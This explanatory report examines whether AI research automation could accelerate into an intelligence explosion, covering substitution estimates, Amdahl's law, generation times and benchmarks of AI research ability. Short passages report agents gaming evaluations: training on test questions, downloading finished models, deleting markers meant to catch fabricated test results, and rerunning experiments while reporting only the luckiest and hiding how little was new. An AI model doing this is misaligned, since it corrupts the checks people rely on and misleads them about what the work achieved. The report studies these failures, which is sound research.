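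Suppose a company's compute stays fixed, and labour and compute have equal weight in its research.

| Research labour | Research effort if σ = 0 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 266 |

With σ at 0.5, no number of researchers can more than double the research effort.

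Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee. A company that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix.

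They ran the calculation in two ways and got opposite answers. Using raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models each company could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and compute strong complements.

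The answers differ because compute became cheaper while the largest models grew. If compute falls to a tenth of its old price but the largest models need 100 times as much of it, a full-sized experiment costs ten times more than before. Over the period, companies shifted their spending from staff to compute. If they wanted raw compute, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, as they would if it could replace staff. If they wanted full-sized experiments, they were spending a growing share on something that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

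There isn't enough good data to tell which description is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The exact ratio doesn't affect σ if it stayed constant, but if it changed a lot, the second result could be badly wrong. The first result depends heavily on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just on the complements side of 1.

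If labour and compute are complements, a loop running on fixed hardware could accelerate indefinitely only if each discovery made the next ones much easier to find. In that case human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The most promising way round the problem is to learn more from small experiments. A company that can predict how a full-sized model will behave from a run a thousandth of the size can do a thousand experiments with the computing power of one full-sized run. But this is a one-time gain, and it would keep the loop accelerating only if AI kept getting better at such predictions. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, but that these may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

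### Software gains that need bigger computers

Some improvements barely show up in small experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without well-known innovations from that period and measured how much compute each one saved. Together, the innovations improved training efficiency by a factor of less than ten. Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested still gave a factor of less than 100.

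Much of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that grow with scale. The largest was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the compute developers used in 2023 and estimated that the switch made training 352 times more efficient. A better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360 times.

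This is a long extrapolation, since the biggest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights. The total is also still 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate, and the experiments left out improvements in data and everything after 2023. But the difference between small and large scales is big enough to strengthen the suspicion that historical estimates of *r* are too high for a loop on fixed hardware.

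Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding and illustrate its most extreme form with a formula:

capability = min(A, T) · T

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* again to 1,000 adds no capability until the company gets more compute. Automated researchers could therefore produce better algorithms that no existing computer is large enough to exploit.

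They also suggest how algorithms might keep improving without more compute. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have large computers. A company with a fixed amount of compute would look for improvements that worked within that limit, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but it can't be tested against the historical record, because leading developers' compute grew throughout the period.

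If software does need growing amounts of hardware, the loop also depends on money, electricity and planning permission. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Data

Language models learn first from text that people have written. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. Developers can pay experts for more examples, but experts can't easily demonstrate skills they don't have.

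The main alternative is synthetic data, which models generate themselves. It works best when something outside the model can check the results. Suppose a model attempts a hard mathematics problem 100 times and a checking program finds that seven of the answers are right. Training on those seven makes the model better at such problems. Without the checker, it would also train on the 93 wrong answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, includes in the case against an explosion the point that models get worse when they train themselves without an outside signal.

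Such signals are easy to get in AI research, where an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the resulting model learned faster. In biology the check may be a slow, expensive experiment with an ambiguous result. Ord doubts that current methods would work well, even with unlimited compute, where answers can't be scored automatically. He adds that existing data lacks much of what people know but never put into words. A shortage of data might therefore limit what the resulting AI was good at without stopping the loop.

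Researchers disagree about how serious the data shortage is. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. They also cite an earlier study, which found that better algorithms mainly get more out of the same data. If that study is right, data need not become a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues think that cleaning up web text probably gives a one-time boost, but that companies could keep producing new exercises for reinforcement learning, perhaps using AI to design them.

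### Work that AI can't speed up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and ten of those days are work that only people can do. Even if AI does the rest instantly, the project can't go more than ten times faster.

Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here *f* is the share of the work that AI can speed up and *S* is how many times faster AI makes that share.

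| Share AI can speed up | Whole project if AI is 10 times faster | If AI is 1,000 times faster | If AI is instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

According to Benjamin Jones in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, how far AI accelerates a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law covers only the first two. It assumes the strongest possible bottleneck, since the project needs every hour of the human work however well AI does everything else.

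A real laboratory might be able to compensate partly. If people had less time to judge which ideas were promising, for example, AI could test more of them. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, which makes them complements but doesn't fix their proportions. With a tenth of the tasks left to people, Tadepalli's formula gives a ceiling of about 370 times the original research effort, compared with ten times if the proportions were fixed. Research would approach the higher ceiling only with an enormous supply of AI labour, but the difference shows how much the popular version of the argument depends on an assumption about how far tasks can substitute for one another.

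The human share of the work can also shrink. Under Amdahl's law, reducing it from 10% to 5% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 20 times, and reducing it to 1% raises the maximum to 100 times. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but progress can keep accelerating if AI labour becomes efficient enough and the human share falls fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

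The loop could slow because the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* says that current systems lack research taste and the ability to choose problems, both of which an intelligence explosion would probably need. Taste is hard to train because nobody has an automatic way to score it, although the survey describes a first attempt at a formal theory of what makes a problem interesting. If that led to a reliable test, AI could practise against it. The survey also says that none of the sceptical results limits what AI can achieve while people keep choosing the direction.

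### The time each generation takes

Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every improvement needed a new training run of that length, a company could produce at most four generations of AI a year, however clever the AI researchers were. It could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training. It could also use more efficient methods to shorten the run, but it would then gain less capability. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can produce an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time.

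Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the "generation time". Most models of the loop leave it out because their equations treat progress as continuous, when it comes in steps. He compares these steps to the feedback howl between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. The steps in AI research could last months.

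Write *T*ₙ for the time that generation *n* takes and ΔAₙ for the improvement it brings. Ord proves that AI quality reaches infinity in finite time only if both of these conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Suppose every generation takes three months and each model's quality is the square of the previous model's. Starting from 2, quality rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 by the end of the first year. After two years it is a 78-digit number. This growth is faster than any exponential, but the quality is finite on every date.

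Now suppose that each generation adds only one point of quality but takes half as long as the one before: three months, then six weeks, then three weeks. An infinite number of generations would fit into six months, so quality would become infinite even though the improvements never get bigger. This happens only if the generation time shrinks fast enough. If the tenth generation took a tenth as long as the first, the hundredth a hundredth as long, and so on, the total time would still grow without limit.

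Ord thinks the generation time is very unlikely to fall towards zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of useful changes while the slower parts stayed the same.

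If each generation takes some minimum time, growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. The standard equation doesn't allow this. Ord sketches how such an explosion might go. Progress begins at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations reach the minimum time, growth settles at a steady but much faster rate, provided each generation improves on the last by the same proportion. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches some limit.

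Outsiders would find it hard to tell how far such a process would go. If an AI measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would never reach infinity by continuing that pattern, though it might look as though it would. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times. Some measures can also become infinite harmlessly. If an AI stopped making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between failures would be infinite, but its score would only have risen to 100%. Ord similarly warns that METR's time horizon could in theory become infinite while the AI still lacked abilities that the tasks don't test.

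The loop could still be fast and dangerous even if each generation takes some minimum time. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace never rose again, each year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

### How many researchers can work at once

In the standard model, a large enough workforce could finish any research almost immediately. Even if doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, a million times as many would make it a thousand times as fast, so a month's work would take 43 minutes.

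In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. For example, some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, however many chips are used. A company couldn't avoid these steps by testing every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion weights could only be 0 or 1, there would be far too many possible models to store, let alone test.

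Trammell proposes that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide, coordinate and combine their work. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is one example of this technology. If a company had a million AI researchers but could usefully coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 would add little.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens after full automation |
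| --- | --- |
| At least as fast as the research workforce grows | The standard model's answer holds |
| More slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than technology as a whole | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

These outcomes assume that ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If they do, the loop fades whatever the state of parallelization technology.

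AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with everything the old ones know, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in the number that can work together. But copies also share the same blind spots, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train more varied AI researchers.

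Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, and objects mainly to forecasts of its timing that ignore this limit. Hardly anyone has studied how quickly parallelization technology improves. Researchers could give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time, to find out when the extra agents start repeating each other's work.

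### How much room is left

Some kinds of improvement are near their limit. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the code that carries out a chip's basic calculations runs at 50% efficiency, it can become at most twice as efficient. Other algorithms have already improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

Forethought estimates that training could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient, which is equivalent to between 20 and 53 more doublings. At one doubling every 4.5 months, the starting pace in Chan and colleagues' example, these would take between 7.5 and 20 years without acceleration. Even the low end is more than the nine doublings in that example. But neural networks may not be able to get that far.

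Ord lists several places where progress could stop early. The best possible neural network might be much less intelligent than the best possible program of some other kind, and the best silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows. The first AI to enter the loop might also have a limitation that its successors inherit and can't overcome.

Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and it could still lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage. Ord warns against assuming that every explosion would continue until it reached the limits of perfect reasoning. Two loops could stall after producing AI systems of very different ability.

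## How much AI research AI systems can do in tests

Whether the feedback loop speeds up depends partly on how much of the research can be done by AI. An AI research project has roughly five steps. For example, a team might want a small language model to make fewer arithmetic mistakes.

| Step | In this project | How a test can score it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a question | Deciding that arithmetic mistakes are worth studying | Experts have to judge |
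| Proposing an idea | Training the model to check its answers by working backwards | By trying the idea |
| Writing code | Changing the training program | By running the program |
| Running experiments | Training 20 versions and restarting those that crash | By whether usable results come out |
| Judging results | Deciding whether a two-point gain is real and what to try next | Partly, by how well later experiments go |

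AI does best at writing code and running experiments. On problems with a clear score, the best model has also designed experiments better than human experts. AI is much weaker when nobody has told it what a good result looks like.

### Time horizons

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model it then fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has this form:

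chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do a task, *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is eight hours and *k* is 1.2, the model completes about 92% of one-hour tasks, 70% of four-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks. Someone who needed an 80% success rate could use it only for tasks of up to two and a half hours.

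Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for eight hours. Its success rate also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would, so someone who already knew the project would need less time.

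Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Between 2019 and 2025, they doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

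### Why long tasks are hard to measure

Timing people on tasks gets very expensive as the tasks get longer. METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of expert work to have two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks. That is more than one full-time employee works in a year and a half. In January 2026, METR's suite of 228 tasks included 31 that would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others.

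The test suite also had too few tasks that were hard enough for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours on that suite was unreliable. The estimates also depend on the tasks and testing software used. When METR moved to the larger suite and new software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214.

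The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An untested possibility is that METR's most skilled people attempted the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could also distort the doubling time.

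Even when AI time horizons double at a steady rate, some doublings can be easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

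### Training a model

Good programmers don't necessarily know how to train a model well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many tests of AI research, most of which a computer can score. In one, PostTrainBench, an agent receives a small language model that has only been pre-trained. The agent has ten hours on one high-end chip to raise the model's score on a particular exam, for example in mathematics, using any post-training method.

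In the first results, from early 2026, the models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2%, while the versions that AI companies had post-trained averaged 51.1%. Agents could beat the companies' versions on a narrow target. One agent trained a small Google model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model instead of training one.

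The companies had large teams and far more than ten hours, so the gap doesn't show that an agent is worse than an engineer given the same ten hours. The gap also comes from models that are now several generations old.

Newer agents have beaten people at a narrower task, the NanoGPT speedrun, which involves training a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. The company Prime Intellect reported that its agents did better than its human baseline. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of its results on a budget version of the speedrun. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

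### A loop that keeps what works

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a simple research loop called autoresearch. It needs one agent, one chip and one file of code that trains a small language model.

1. The agent reads the code and the record of earlier experiments.
2. It proposes a change, such as a different learning rate, and edits the file.
3. It trains the small model for five minutes.
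4. It measures how well the small model predicts text that wasn't in the training data.
5. If the score has improved, it keeps the change. If not, it restores the old file. Then it starts again.

Over about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes to code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand, and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. The low success rate hardly mattered because each change took only five minutes to test.

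Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, is an earlier and more elaborate version. It keeps a population of programs instead of one, so a program that is only second best now can still lead to the best one later. A language model edits some of the better programs, a computer scores the results, and AlphaEvolve keeps the best ones for further editing. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969. It also improved the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power.

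A loop like this optimises its score, so it also keeps changes that raise the score only by luck. If each useless change has a 2% chance of looking like an improvement, testing 700 of them will produce about 14 false discoveries. Karpathy guarded against this by testing the successful changes on a larger model, where they still helped.

Deliberate cheating is harder to guard against. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that modify their own code, researchers wanted an agent to stop making up results for software tests it hadn't run. The agent raised its score by deleting the markers the researchers used to detect made-up results, without solving the problem.

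### Whether the next improvement comes more easily

Autoresearch doesn't close the feedback loop, because the small model it improves will never do research. The agent making the changes is no better after 700 of them than it was at the start. AlphaEvolve comes closer, because it runs on Google's Gemini models and cut Gemini's training time by 1% by speeding up one piece of the training code. But a 1% saving will hardly make the next Gemini better at finding further savings.

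AIDE², which the company Weco released in 2026, is designed to improve the AI system that does the research. An inner loop runs experiments, much as autoresearch does, while an outer loop changes the tools and instructions that the inner loop uses. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the outer loop tests each change on separate benchmarks and keeps the changes that improve scores. This makes the inner loop better at research, but it doesn't necessarily make the outer loop better at improving the inner loop.

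To test whether an improved AI system is better at making further improvements, researchers would have to give it and the original system the same starting point and budget, then compare their progress. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports a similar experiment. When the agents could modify themselves, their score on a benchmark of real software faults rose from 20% to 50%. When the original agent had to make all the changes, the score rose less. This suggests that the improved agents were somewhat better at making improvements, but they could improve only the code around their language model, which stayed the same.

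The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that systems have become better at producing their next update in limited settings, but that no study has established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

### Designing experiments

Autoresearch can try hundreds of bad ideas because its experiments are short. When each experiment takes hours on expensive chips, a researcher has to choose carefully. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models make these choices on eight open-ended problems typical of work at leading AI companies. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent did all the programming for every model, so a model couldn't do well just by being a better programmer.

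Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best attempt on each problem as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less experimental compute, at about a thirtieth of the cost. If a shortage of compute limits a company's research, this is equivalent to having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be small.

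Sherburn's two measures give different rates of progress. Measured by compute saved, the best models have doubled their advantage about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by final scores, their advantage is still doubling every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both can be right if experiments bring diminishing returns. When an expert uses 20 hours of computing time to get from 78 points to 80, a model that reaches 80 early saves a lot of compute but may still finish with only 81.

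### Discovering a new method

In *TasteVal*, Sherburn chose the problem and the score. Epoch AI's InnovationEval leaves more to the agent, which must invent a training method, implement it, test it and decide when to stop. The agent's target is the improvement achieved by SDPO, a method from a recent paper in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models in the main test had never seen the paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time.

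*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the figure was only 15% when scores were compared after similar amounts of training time. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did essentially nothing, achieving 2% of SDPO's gain, according to the full report (Owen, 2026).

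Fable 5 and Sol both described their methods at length but hid how little was new and how little it helped. Both also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest. Fable 5's working notes described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its repeats at all. Someone using these agents for research would have had to check everything.

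Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original, so inventing the idea wasn't the only difficulty. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because SDPO is a success that researchers chose to publish, and most research ideas fail. A human team with the same 3,000 hours might also have found nothing. InnovationEval doesn't include such a team, and it covers only one paper so far.

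### Writing a paper

Kirgis and colleagues tested still more of the process. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives in use differs from its training data. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus chips for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

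Reviewers gave the papers scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections. One called the methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

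The agents could not judge when they had tested an idea fairly. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents dropped these ideas after tests on tiny or artificial datasets. One agent had planned around 40 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unused, even though AI reviewers had repeatedly said that the papers weren't good enough. The agents responded to the reviews by adding caveats rather than trying something else.

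Unlike InnovationEval, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Still, two projects are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they compared the papers with their own answers.

A paper written by an AI system has passed peer review, which seems to contradict these results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a system that generated ideas, ran experiments, and wrote and reviewed papers. A later version, also from Sakana AI, produced three papers that entered blind review at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Chris Lu and colleagues described the project in *Nature* in 2026.

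That was a real achievement, but a much easier test. Workshops accept far more of their submissions than the main conferences do, and Sakana's staff had picked the three papers from a larger number. If each paper had a 30% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one would be accepted was 66%. Peer review is also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues note that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

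Automated reviewers don't yet solve this problem. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer can't be trusted alone. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, it was also the most lenient tool, and it recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts rejected.

### Deciding what is worth doing

Few tests measure how well AI systems choose research questions. METR comes close by having models design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although the best models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Both can be true if a design can be competent without measuring anything METR wants to know.

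Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) tested five models on 25 machine-learning challenges in which agents had 12 hours to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five fell short of the target.

### Why high scores and bad papers go together

One reason is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can score. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

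A score also lets an agent that is wrong 97% of the time make steady progress, because it can find and undo each mistake within minutes. If there is no score, the agent has to recognise its good ideas unaided, and more computing power won't help if it abandons them after a poor test, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did.

Opus 5.5 did show some judgement. It interpreted ambiguous results better than Sherburn's experts when somebody else had defined success. Some of the contrast may also be due to the timing of the tests, since Opus 5.5 is newer than any model Kirgis and colleagues used. A weakness found in the summer of 2026 could be much smaller by the end of the year.

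High scores on well-defined tasks still overstate what models can do in ordinary work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons projected from METR's tasks are more than 30 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured on their internal work. But a model can be useful without finishing a project alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people using Fable 5 to speed up a training script needed 4.4 hours to match what others did in eight hours with Opus 4.6.

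The biggest gap in the evidence about the feedback loop is how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies consists of improving well-defined scores. If most of it does, AI could automate a large part of the loop even if no conference would accept the papers it writes. If progress depends on occasional new ideas like the transformer, agents that abandon their best hypotheses after five hours would leave the most important step to people.

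## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI can do well in research tests without speeding up the company that built it. Staff might use it badly, or lose the time it saves because they have to wait for chips. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures on how AI had changed their own work. The easiest figures to collect, such as the share of code written by AI, are the weakest evidence about the pace of AI progress. The best evidence is the rate at which a company's models improve, but that rate is hard to measure, and it is even harder to work out why it changes.

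### Who writes the code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Infobae reported that a securities filing in October put the share at over 90% for September.

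If AI writes 90% of a company's code, people could be writing a tenth as much as before if the total is unchanged, or the same amount if the total has grown tenfold.

The share also doesn't measure quality. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026, though not all employees agreed.

### Eight times the code

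Output per engineer is a better measure because it can show a speed-up. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In the third quarter, the figure was over 45 times, according to the October filing.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic lists this among the jobs nobody would have done without AI, so it did not save the company four years of work.

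In September, OpenAI published similar figures in *Research acceleration* (2026). Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. By mid-August, its research department was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026). Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. The median researcher used about $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000.

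These figures mostly measure effort. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea adds as much to the 3.1 figure as one that makes a discovery in the same time. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR works out what eight times the code might mean for research. The simplest version is:

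*U* = *M*^*β*

Here *M* is the increase in code, and *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be half. *U* is the uplift, or how many times faster a researcher without AI would have to do everything to be as productive as one with AI. If *M* is 8, *U* is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This assumes that AI doesn't help with thinking, writing or meetings.

The uplift is a little under three whether or not extra code can make up for a lack of thinking. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will spend less of their time coding. Code output could then have grown eightfold only if AI had made coding about 23 times faster, which would have freed many hours for thinking. If extra code can replace a lot of thinking, researchers will spend more time coding, and AI need only have made coding about five times faster to produce the same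 growth.

But this works only because the two effects nearly cancel when *M* is close to eight, and they don't when it is 45. The last column of this table applies Kwa's equations to the newer figure, with σ now measuring how easily code can replace other research work.

| σ | Uplift if code output rises 8-fold | Uplift if code output rises 45-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 2.7 | 3.7 |
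| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 2.9 | 12.2 |

A larger increase in code therefore leaves more doubt about how much faster the research is going.

Kwa then allows for AI helping less with code where mistakes matter most, which lowers the uplift implied by the eightfold increase to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 to correct for this lowers the estimated uplift to about two. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

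Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush objected to inferring so much from a single number. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines as a person would and half of the code is nearly worthless, Anthropic is producing only about 2.7 times as much useful code, and the square root of that is about 1.6. Some of the code also goes into products Anthropic sells and may do little for its research.

Researchers who work faster still need chips for experiments, so a company speeds up less than its staff do. Kwa estimates the company's speedup with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, a staff uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times faster, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5. This helps explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace,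 even though its engineers merged eight times as much code.

### The 26% of research that Claude leads

In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) says the company calculated this from about 15,000 tasks, which it gathered from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how people and AI did each type of task. A separate Claude model then rated AI's role on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI does most of the task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. No task reached level 5, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

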